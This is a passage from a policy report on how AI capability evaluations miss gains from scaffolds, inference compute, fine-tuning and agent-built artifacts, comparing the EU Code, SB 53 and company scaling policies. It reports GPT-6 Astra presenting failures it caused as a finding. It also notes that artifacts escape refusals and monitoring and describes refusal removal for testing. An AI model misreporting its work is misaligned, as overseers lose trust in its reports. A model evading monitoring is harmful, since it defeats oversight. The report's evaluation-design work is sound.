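
### Restricted data and physical equipment

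A developer cannot test its model with secret data that only a government agency holds. The agency can run that test, but it has good reasons not to publish the result. Goemans and colleagues cite partnerships between AI developers and national security institutions as a sign that governments will increasingly connect models to such data. These partnerships are evidence that governments could make models more capable this way, but not that any government has done so.

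Davidson and colleagues found that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute, which suggests that the gain from secret data could be large. But that figure comes from published research on particular tasks and, like other very high compute-equivalent gains, may be inflated. Nobody outside the agencies that may have tried it therefore knows how much secret data would add to a current model.

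What a model can do through a robot depends partly on the hardware. The same model might open a door with one robot arm and fail with another, and a text-only test could not predict either result. Known faults can also become more dangerous, since a mistake that misinforms someone in a chat window could injure them if the model makes it while controlling a machine.

Goemans and colleagues cite robotics systems from Google and NVIDIA, among others, in which models of this kind turn instructions into physical action. Such systems can adapt to new tasks without separate training for each. They show that connecting a model to a robot works, but it is still conjecture that this has given a general-purpose model a dangerous ability that its evaluation missed.

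### Ability turned into separate artifacts

An AI agent can also build something that does a job without the agent, such as a small specialised model or an ordinary program. The developer's refusals and monitoring do not apply to that artifact, and a test of the original model does not measure what the artifact can do. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) is an early measurement of how well agents can build such artifacts.

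The researchers gave ten models three repetitive text tasks: extracting product details from shop listings, judging whether a product fits a customer's search, and detecting text written by AI. Each task had between 2.6 and 5.6 million items. Working as an agent, each model received all the items without the answers, along with one graphics chip, ten hours and 5 million tokens. That allowed only one or two tokens per item, too few for the model to answer each one itself, so it had to find a method that used fewer tokens and apply it to the whole set. The researchers compared the result with the same model's direct score, which they measured by asking it about 1,000 items one at a time.

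In 48 of 60 runs, the artifact scored below the 95% confidence interval for the model's direct score. The table shows how widely the scores varied on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Model | Direct score | Artifact's score | Share kept | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product details | Opus 5 | 0.483 | 0.461 | 95% | $31.40 |
| Product details | GPT-5.6 Terra | about 0.44 | 0.405 | about 92% | $3.16 |
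| Product details | Sonnet 5 | 0.444 | 0.154 | 35% | $6.82 |
| Search relevance | GLM-5.3 | 0.593 | 0.497 | 84% | $5.00 |
| Search relevance | Opus 5 | 0.609 | 0.499 | 82% | $26.28 |
| Search relevance | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.573 | 0.265 | 46% | $1.39 |

Having Opus 5 answer every question about product details directly would have cost an estimated $27,914. The artifact kept 95% of the score at about 1/889 of that cost. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra had nearly the same direct score on this task, but Terra's artifacts were far better. In both of its runs, Sonnet 5 had prompted a small existing model without training it. An evaluator could not have predicted this difference from the direct scores alone.

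The agents' methods were often poor. In 31 runs, the artifact did worse than the better of two small models that the researchers trained with a fixed script and the same number of tokens. The token limit ended 21 runs, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered a complete set of answers. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limit. Opus 5's score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, higher than its direct score. But most of the deficit remained, and 47 of the 60 runs still scored below the direct score's interval.

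The study used a single scaffold and two runs per model on each task, so a better set-up might produce better artifacts. Its tasks were harmless, so it does not show whether a dangerous skill would transfer in the same way. For a narrow skill, an exploit may be enough to transfer the ability, since it runs without the model that wrote it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each.

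### When benchmarks overstate useful ability

Benchmarks can also make a model look more useful than it is. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record with a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That month, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any of the tasks.

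In an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

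A model that scores 65% may leave a person with more than a third of the work, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones. The selection of tasks, however, makes the overall result look worse, because if researchers drop each task once a model can do it, only tasks that the models fail will remain. Hong and colleagues, for example, removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

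Tests of real work can also understate what AI can do. In the first version of the test described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI to do each task and acknowledged that much more effort was possible. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI does a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent's score rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The testers had also improved the scaffold, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the model.

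Even so, several tests of this kind have found the same weakness. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 led on a set of 91 tasks but fully solved only 3%. Stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details that required combining several sources. A user may not notice such errors without redoing much of the work.

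Low scores on real work are still weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker can succeed despite failures. Epoch AI counts a task as failed if an employee's manager would have sent the work back. The espionage group had people to check Claude's output and could discard whatever was wrong. It gained access to several organisations, though most of its targets are not known to have been breached.

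## What written evaluation rules look at, and what would trigger a new test

A second test can detect capability gains that appear after the first, but a developer has little reason to run one unless a rule requires it. Written rules therefore limit which gains evaluations can detect.

Six sets of rules matter most here. The EU's AI Act determines which models face the strictest duties, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can meet those duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The other three are companies' own policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

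| Rules | What the developer assesses | What brings it into scope | Elicitation required | What forces a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | The model | More than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or a Commission decision | None in this article | Crossing the threshold, or a Commission decision |
| EU Code | The model, including foreseeable uses in larger systems | Systemic risk under the Act, if the developer has signed the Code | State of the art; must match likely misusers and expected use | A material change in ability, tools, inference compute, use or test methods; an update every six months |
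| SB 53 | The company's risk management and its models | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | None; the company describes its own method | A new or substantially modified model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The company's models and their combined risk | All public models and some internal ones | None specified | A report every three to six months; a significantly more capable model |
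| OpenAI, April 2025 | A planned deployment of a model or agent | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold | Best available scaffolds, highest settings, almost no refusals | A new model, or a significant change in how OpenAI deploys one |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model | Frontier models | Suitable scaffolds and other additions | A new version with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance |

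### What a training-compute threshold counts

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that this threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what goes into the total. Developers count pre-training, fine-tuning and the computation they spend on generating private synthetic data, including any samples they discard. They need not count evaluations, failed experiments or the training of a teacher model whose outputs they use for distillation. For some large models, the guidelines give the approximation

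*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. An invented model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (7.5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold.

Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. An attempt by this model therefore takes about 10¹⁸ operations with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 × 10¹⁹ with 100 million. The larger budget gives the model 40 times as much computation per attempt, which can determine whether a model finishes AISI's long network attack. But *C* is still 9 × 10²⁴, because the formula has no term for tokens used after training.

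Adding inference compute to the total would not solve the problem, because the total would grow with every use of the model, while the gain in capability depends on how much computation a single attempt may use. The invented model is 10²⁴ operations below the threshold, so 25,000 of the longer attempts would push it across. Ordinary users could also push it across with 2.5 trillion tokens of short conversations, although none of those conversations would make the model more capable.

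Fine-tuning counts toward the threshold, but it usually uses too little compute to matter. The retraining in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of the threshold. The guidelines normally treat an outside company that fine-tunes a model as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's threshold likewise counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not inference.

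The threshold can also miss a model whose developer considers it worth testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. With the peak chip speed and the 50% utilisation that the Commission uses in its own examples, that comes to

2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

The model was below the threshold for the European presumption unless private synthetic data added a great deal, but OpenAI chose to put it through worst-case fine-tuning before release.

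### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists, which gives a regulator earlier notice than any capability evaluation can. Companies have to reserve chips well ahead of a large training run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

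The number is also hard to dispute. Two people counting honestly from the same training records should get similar totals. By contrast, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same games, and both scores were legitimate. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so the true total behind a reported 9 × 10²⁴ could be on either side of the threshold, but few models will be that close.

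A simple threshold also spares most companies the cost of a full assessment. The experts who chaired work on the Code's safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They added that the threshold may have been suitable when the Act passed but might soon become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

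The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy. In its published answers on the Act, it accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, "for example, through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". It can designate such a model individually, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the tools a model can access. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

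The threshold works fairly well as a first filter. It does not account for inference, but this does little harm for a model above the threshold, because the developer must then assess the model by other means. The gap is more serious for smaller models, including many with open weights, that become dangerous only in a good scaffold or with a large budget. The Commission has to notice such a model before it can designate it.

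### What the EU Code requires of a test

The European Commission's Code applies to models, not AI systems, but under it, developers should consider the systems people might build with those models. Their assessments should include the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

Appendix 3.2 requires developers to elicit a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, to reduce the risk that a test misses an ability or that the model deceives the testers. Examples include fine-tuning, prompting, and adjusting inference compute, scaffolds and tools. The elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do. It must also match the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools in systems that the developer plans or that already exist for similar models. A developer that stopped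 its tests at 2.5 million tokens while its customers ran agents for 50 million would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

The Code also requires that testers have enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can look for software faults and refusals that lower the scores. It suggests at least 20 business days for most combinations of risk and test, which would give a team some time to find problems like the grading faults in CORE-Bench.

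These rules don't set a minimum number of tokens or name a scaffold. A minimum set in July 2025 would probably have been too low by 2026, because larger token budgets began to improve results on AISI's cyber tests only in November 2025. But without figures, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has to judge in each case whether a developer's methods were state of the art.

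Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

### When the Code calls for another assessment

Before release, a signatory to the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that argument would fail. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the argument. Examples include further post-training, additional tools, more inference compute, changed uses of the model, serious incidents or near misses, and better evaluation methods. A published scaffold that doubled scores on a dangerous task could therefore be grounds for an update even if the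 weights stayed the same.

If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish a full new assessment before releasing it. For other events, it must act within a reasonable time after learning of the grounds. An outsider's scaffold may therefore be in use for months before anyone has to respond. The Code asks developers to monitor use after release and suggests watching software repositories, public forums and known malware. That may reveal a published scaffold, but a criminal group is likely to keep its own private.

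Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. Affordances include the tools and computing power available to the model. The exception is reasonable for a model that nobody has altered, but a developer that has not repeated its tests with current methods does not know whether people can now get the model to do more.

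Another exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. It can then skip both outside evaluation and the six-monthly update. Lightweight benchmarks are a weak basis for this exception because two models may score alike on them but differ on hard tasks that take many tokens.

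The Code also requires a safety margin to cover gains that no event reveals. The margin must account for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but the developer chooses its size.

### Who decides that a model has changed under SB 53

SB 53 regulates developers more than individual tests. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

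The law lets each company explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. A company could count a new scaffold or a much larger token budget, but the law does not require this, and it sets no standard for elicitation. It mainly makes companies publish their own rules and penalises them for breaking those rules. Its protection against later gains in capability therefore depends heavily on how each company writes its framework.

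### Anthropic's old triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two explicit triggers for a comprehensive assessment of a new or existing model. The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute over the last model to be comprehensively assessed. Anthropic defined effective compute in much the same way as a compute-equivalent gain, so a scaffold with a gain of 5 would have met this trigger as written, but Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, before anyone adds a scaffold.

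The other trigger was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including, according to a footnote, better prompting and agent scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for these improvements. This was crude, but the six months would run out whether or not anyone noticed a particular new technique.

The policy also required Anthropic's tests to show that researchers with resources comparable to those of realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. The researchers had to test versions without safety training and consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to forecast informally how much elicitation would improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

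These rules were already less specific than the originals. According to the change log in Anthropic's current policy, the first version, from 2023, required testing every three months, 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer. Anthropic removed those figures in October 2024. It found that the three-month interval made teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones, and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. Testing more often can mean testing less thoroughly, and a hurried test with poor elicitation can give false reassurance.

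### What replaced them

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this scheme with Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each report must include capability and alignment evaluations for each of these models, a description of the safeguards, and an overall judgement of the risk.

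Between reports, two events require a separate analysis: the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, and a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither applies when an existing public model becomes more capable because someone has built a better scaffold or bought more computation.

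The new schedule sets when Anthropic must publish reports. It looks stricter than the old six-month limit, but the policy does not say that each report must include new tests of older models, so Anthropic could comply by citing earlier results. The policy also no longer contains the old elicitation standard. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

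Williams and Freund analyse the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They regret the loss of Anthropic's implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but they welcome the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models. Their list of changes omits the re-test triggers but includes the removal of cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as an ability under continuing assessment. This removal matters more here than it would if we treated a model's ability as fixed, because much of the best evidence of gains from scaffolds and inference compute comes from hacking tests.

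Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and those duties may require tests that the voluntary policy no longer mentions. Frequent public reports could also lead readers, particularly outside reviewers, to question old results. But the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

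### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework has the clearest elicitation standard of the three company policies. Under it, tests should approximate what the relevant attacker could extract, using the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights. The gpt-oss study followed this approach but used simple scaffolds, which shows that even a clear standard leaves much to judgement.

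OpenAI's framework covers new models and can also apply to a new agent, a distilled model that turns out unexpectedly capable, or an existing model that OpenAI deploys in a significantly different way, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI also says it will watch for new elicitation techniques and reconsider its evaluations as needed. This commitment could cover a scaffold built by an outsider, but the framework sets no date or amount of improvement that would require a new test.

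Google DeepMind asks its testers to add scaffolds to a model so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it. After the first release, it assesses later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. This covers changes that Google makes, but an outsider's scaffold would not trigger a new assessment because it does not produce a new version of the model.

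In their first policies, OpenAI planned new tests after a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase. Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress. None of these numerical triggers remains in the versions compared here.

### Which gains would trigger a new test

The next table shows which rules include an event that would call for another assessment of an existing model. It leaves out the regular reports required under Anthropic's version 3.4 and the Code, because those reports don't have to include new tests.

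| Source of the gain | Compute thresholds | EU Code | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | No | Yes, if material | After six months | No | If the developer releases a significant change |
| Scaffold or tools | No | Yes, if material and the developer knows | After six months | No | If the developer releases a significant change |
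| Fine-tuning | Counts, but usually too small | Yes, if material and the developer knows | After six months, or at fourfold effective compute | Only if Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model | If the developer releases a significant change |
| Outside assets | No | Only if the developer knows | No, if the asset is confidential | No | No |
| Learning in use | No, unless the developer updates the weights | Only if the developer knows | After six months, at best | No | No clear event |

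Confidential outside assets are the only source of capability that will normally not trigger a new test, because the developer may never learn of them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explicitly excluded them by covering only "widely accessible" improvements, which it defined as techniques that need no confidential information.

Learning in use comes close to this. When a system improves because its scaffold has saved useful notes, no one has released a new model or product, and the change may be too gradual to count as an event. Of the current rules, only the Code clearly covers this case, and only once the developer has grounds to think the model's abilities have changed.

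Gains that outsiders make with scaffolds and extra computation are easier to notice, because people often publish them. Since Anthropic dropped its six-month trigger, the Code is the only one of these texts that names an increase in inference compute as a reason to reassess an existing model. All the duties fall on the developer, so a person who downloads an open-weight model and builds a better scaffold usually doesn't have to test the result or tell anyone.

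A developer could reply that these gaps matter little when it releases a stronger model every few months. It tests each new model with current methods, and an attacker will usually prefer the new model to an old one in a new scaffold. This argument is good when applied to closed frontier models. It is weaker for open-weight models, which stay available without the developer's safeguards, and for a closed model that has lighter safeguards than its successor because it once scored below a threshold.

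### What system cards disclose about the set-up

Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a document released with the model. Outsiders need to know the token budget and scaffold used in a test to judge whether a low score is still informative a year later.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with Appendix 3.2 of the Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it credits Anthropic with adjusting inference compute in two areas. The cyber evaluations used flexible token limits, and some of the evaluations on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons gave results for five attempts. These details are useful, but readers can't tell from them whether a failed cyber attempt ended after one million tokens or fifty million, or how long each of the five attempts was.

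OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss give more detail about the scaffold, listing the tools the model had in the hacking tests. Outside testers sometimes disclose more. AISI gives the token limit for each attempt on its network attack, and ARC Prize publishes the scaffold, reasoning effort and cost behind each score. But most of the published sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed gave no token limit.

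The Code requires much fuller disclosure to the AI Office than to the public. A Model Report must describe how the developer elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary needs only a high-level description of the results. Developers have good reasons to withhold some material, such as prompts that help with a biological attack, but publishing an evaluation's token limit would rarely reveal anything dangerous.

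Anthropic (2026) admitted, in an entry listed under October 2024 on its policy page, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. An internal report had recorded the omissions, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much. Without such details, readers who had only the scores could not have checked that judgement.

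## How an evaluation regime could be designed to detect these gains

Existing rules leave most of a test's set-up to the developer, and few call for a new test when an outsider makes a model more capable. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, mostly separately. A regime that combined them would specify in advance whose abilities the tester has to match, how widely to vary the set-up, how far below a threshold a model must score, and which events lead to another test.

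### Deciding whose abilities to match

Nobody can measure the most a model could ever do, because people keep inventing new configurations. Goemans and colleagues suggest the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. According to AISI, malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computation.

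A tester can turn these differences into a profile of a hypothetical user, such as a criminal group with two good programmers, $50,000 and three months. At $10 an attempt, the group could afford 5,000 attempts at hacking tasks. It could copy any published scaffold or write its own, but it could fine-tune a closed model only if the developer sold that service.

Giving an agent knowledge of the subject may matter more than giving it a larger computing budget. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate the redshift of galaxies, which is related to their distance. To do well on most of the tasks, the agent had to find and run a published specialist model. The researchers tried 432 configurations per task, varying the information in the prompt, the time limit, the size of the language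 model and two other settings. Information had the largest effect. Extra time helped only when the agent also had enough information or a capable enough model.

A tester who gives the model a bare task description may measure what a novice could achieve and miss what a specialist could. An evaluation meant to represent an expert attacker should include prompts written by experts. The evidence for this comes from harmless tasks and one family of open-weight models, so the information in a prompt may matter less for hacking or for frontier models.

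Writing a profile takes little effort, but the profile becomes outdated. When token prices halve, the same $50,000 buys twice as many attempts, and once someone publishes a good scaffold, an unskilled group can use a skilled group's methods. Every profile therefore needs a date and regular review. Goemans and colleagues accept that even a developer with a good profile may not foresee everything that outsiders will do.

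### Choosing a token budget

A capability curve, which plots performance against the number of tokens a system is allowed to use, would catch many gains from inference compute. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, the low end of the same curve shows what poorly funded actors could do, and the high end shows what well-funded ones could do.

The tester still has to decide where to end the curve. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to find by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as computation increases. Below such a budget, a model may fail only because the attempt was too short.

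The way attempts end can also suggest whether a larger token budget would help. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating equivalent answers. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens, so a larger budget was more likely to help there.

AISI and Irregular propose choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. With a tiny budget, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. One set of long attempts is enough to calculate it for every smaller budget, as with a success curve.

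The next table uses invented figures for 200 attempts, four at each of 50 hacking tasks.

| Cap per attempt (tokens) | Total cost | Successes | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $80 | 2 | 1% | $40 |
| 10 million | $360 | 24 | 12% | $15 |
| 25 million | $800 | 64 | 32% | $12.50 |
| 50 million | $1,440 | 80 | 40% | $18 |
| 100 million | $2,600 | 84 | 42% | $31 |

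Cost per success is lowest with a cap of 25 million tokens, which would suit a firm that wants routine work done cheaply. A safety tester should set a higher cap. Raising it to 50 million tokens brings 16 more successes at $40 each, and an attacker would gladly pay that for a break-in worth thousands.

Real results show the same pattern. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash on the hacking benchmark Cybench. With a cap of $0.80 per attempt, the model solved 76.1% of the challenges at $1.03 per solved challenge. With a cap of $2.10, it solved 86.4% at $1.45, so each additional solved challenge cost about $4.60. A tester can therefore reasonably start at the cap with the lowest cost per solved challenge, but should keep raising it until another doubling adds too little to affect the decision.

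Individual attempts are affordable, and the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and under $60 at most. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns and paid from under $1 on average for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

A larger difficulty is that the curve may still be rising at the largest budget the tester can fund. On AISI's capture-the-flag suite, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so that experiment did not identify a minimum informative budget for one of the abilities that matter most.

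A curve can also flatten for different reasons. On AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off, Sonnet probably because it could get no further and Mythos probably because it had already completed most of the steps. Any plateau applies only to the scaffold the tester used.

### Testing several scaffolds

A tester could test a model with a plain scaffold shared by all models, with the developer's own product, and with a scaffold built for the dangerous task being evaluated. The first two would follow ARC Prize's double reporting, and the third would represent what a skilled attacker would build.

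The tester has to vary the time budget for each scaffold, because a difference in scores between scaffolds can come from a difference in speed. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran OpenAI models on a repaired version of TerminalBench. Within the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold. With 32 times as much time, most of that gap disappeared, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. Across the agents tested, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time.

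More computation does not always make up for a weaker scaffold. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent looks for security flaws in a program and another tries to exploit them. The system succeeded in 59.3% of first attempts. Codex succeeded in 38.4% with its default token cap, 45.8% with four times as many tokens, and 46.3% with a cap matched to AgentXploit's. A tester who had only raised the token budget would have missed the remaining 13 percentage points.

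Scaffolds that differ only in their prompts add little variety. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling an agent to check its answer hardly changed how much it checked, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed the amount substantially.

Each scaffold also needs repeated attempts, because about 54% of the variation in the scores that Wiedmann and colleagues analysed came from running the same configuration again. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) uses three scaffolds and five models, which makes 15 combinations before any repeats. For a single model, 50 tasks with five attempts in each of three scaffolds makes 750 attempts. These would cost about $7,500 at AISI's average cost per attempt and $45,000 at its maximum. For a frontier developer, the engineers' time to build and debug the scaffolds probably costs more.

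### Removing refusals and training for the worst case

Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench test shows how far refusals can lower a score. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, while Luna, a smaller model in the same family, scored 79.5%. Sol also had the lowest cost per solved challenge of any model, $0.42, because a refusal uses almost no tokens. Cost per solved challenge is therefore misleading unless the tester also reports refusals.

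At a minimum, a developer should test a version of the model trained not to refuse, since attackers may get around the refusals. If the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it should also test a version trained for the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Removing refusals takes relatively few resources, but a serious attempt to produce the worst-case version of a model can require a specialist team and a lot of computation. The developer must also secure the resulting model, which has been made dangerous on purpose. Outside testers usually can't do this work on a closed model without the developer's help. An open-weight model's worst case can still get worse after the test.

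### Leaving a safety margin

A safety margin can allow for a gain from any source, even an unforeseen one, if the gain is smaller than the margin, but it is difficult to choose the margin's size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer only 25% for its account of how it allows for improvements after training. That developer's policy mentions a "safety buffer", but the reviewers wanted to know which enhancements and forecasts the buffer was based on.

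A developer could build the margin from parts that others can check, such as the sampling error in the test, the gain from the last doubling of the token budget, and how much published scaffolds have raised scores on similar tests over the same length of time. The data on scaffolds are poor, so the margin would be an informed guess.

With a margin, some models below the threshold will get safeguards they do not need. Models may then refuse requests from legitimate security researchers, or customers may wait longer for a release. Changing the scaffold has moved some scores by more than 40 points, and a margin that wide would leave few capable models below any threshold. A realistic margin covers ordinary progress until the next test and will sometimes be too small.

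### Testing again when something changes

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger. A capability trigger requires a full new evaluation when a change moves benchmark scores or refusals past a set limit or produces a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger requires updated documentation when a model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift measurably. A component trigger requires disclosure when the provider changes something around the model, such as its tools, system prompt or inference budget.

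These triggers mainly cover changes that a provider makes to its own service, so developers would also have to watch for techniques that outsiders discover. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring agent benchmark leaderboards, code repositories, research papers and social media, and retesting released models when a new technique appears. Under the reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), evaluators define such triggers beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient discovery.

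A full test after every discovery would be wasteful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) suggests that researchers rerun a "sentinel" subset of cases chosen in advance. The European Commission's Code already provides for lighter tests at trigger points, which can include changes in inference compute. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that testers can often reuse task definitions and scoring procedures, so a second test should require fewer resources than the first.

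The minimum size of the subset depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) examined how many tasks a tester needs to reach the same verdict between two agents as the full benchmark. A tester needed 15% of the tasks for AppWorld and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough under the study's main rule.

Another way to save money is to predict the result of an expensive test from a cheap one. *PACE* (2026) predicts scores on four agent benchmarks from a small number of inexpensive test items, with an average error of about 4.0% for 25 items and 3.3% for 400. That may be accurate enough for screening new models. The method is less suitable after a new scaffold is released, because the scaffold could raise the agent's score without changing the model's answers to the cheap items.

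A repeated test can also go wrong because the benchmark has changed. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of TerminalBench's 89 tasks, and 12 of those had broken since release because a dependency, such as a software package or a website, had changed. The tester should therefore rerun the original configuration alongside the new one. If the original's score has changed too, the new scaffold may not be the cause.

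Outsiders also can't confirm that they are testing the model the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine major providers lets them check this. DeepSeek, for example, kept the model name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. Six of the nine have terms of service that restrict or could discourage benchmarking, so the paper proposes legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

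A better system is feasible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version is identical. Similarly, anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model's exact weights and test it again, but the developer can't restrict access to the model if the new result is bad.

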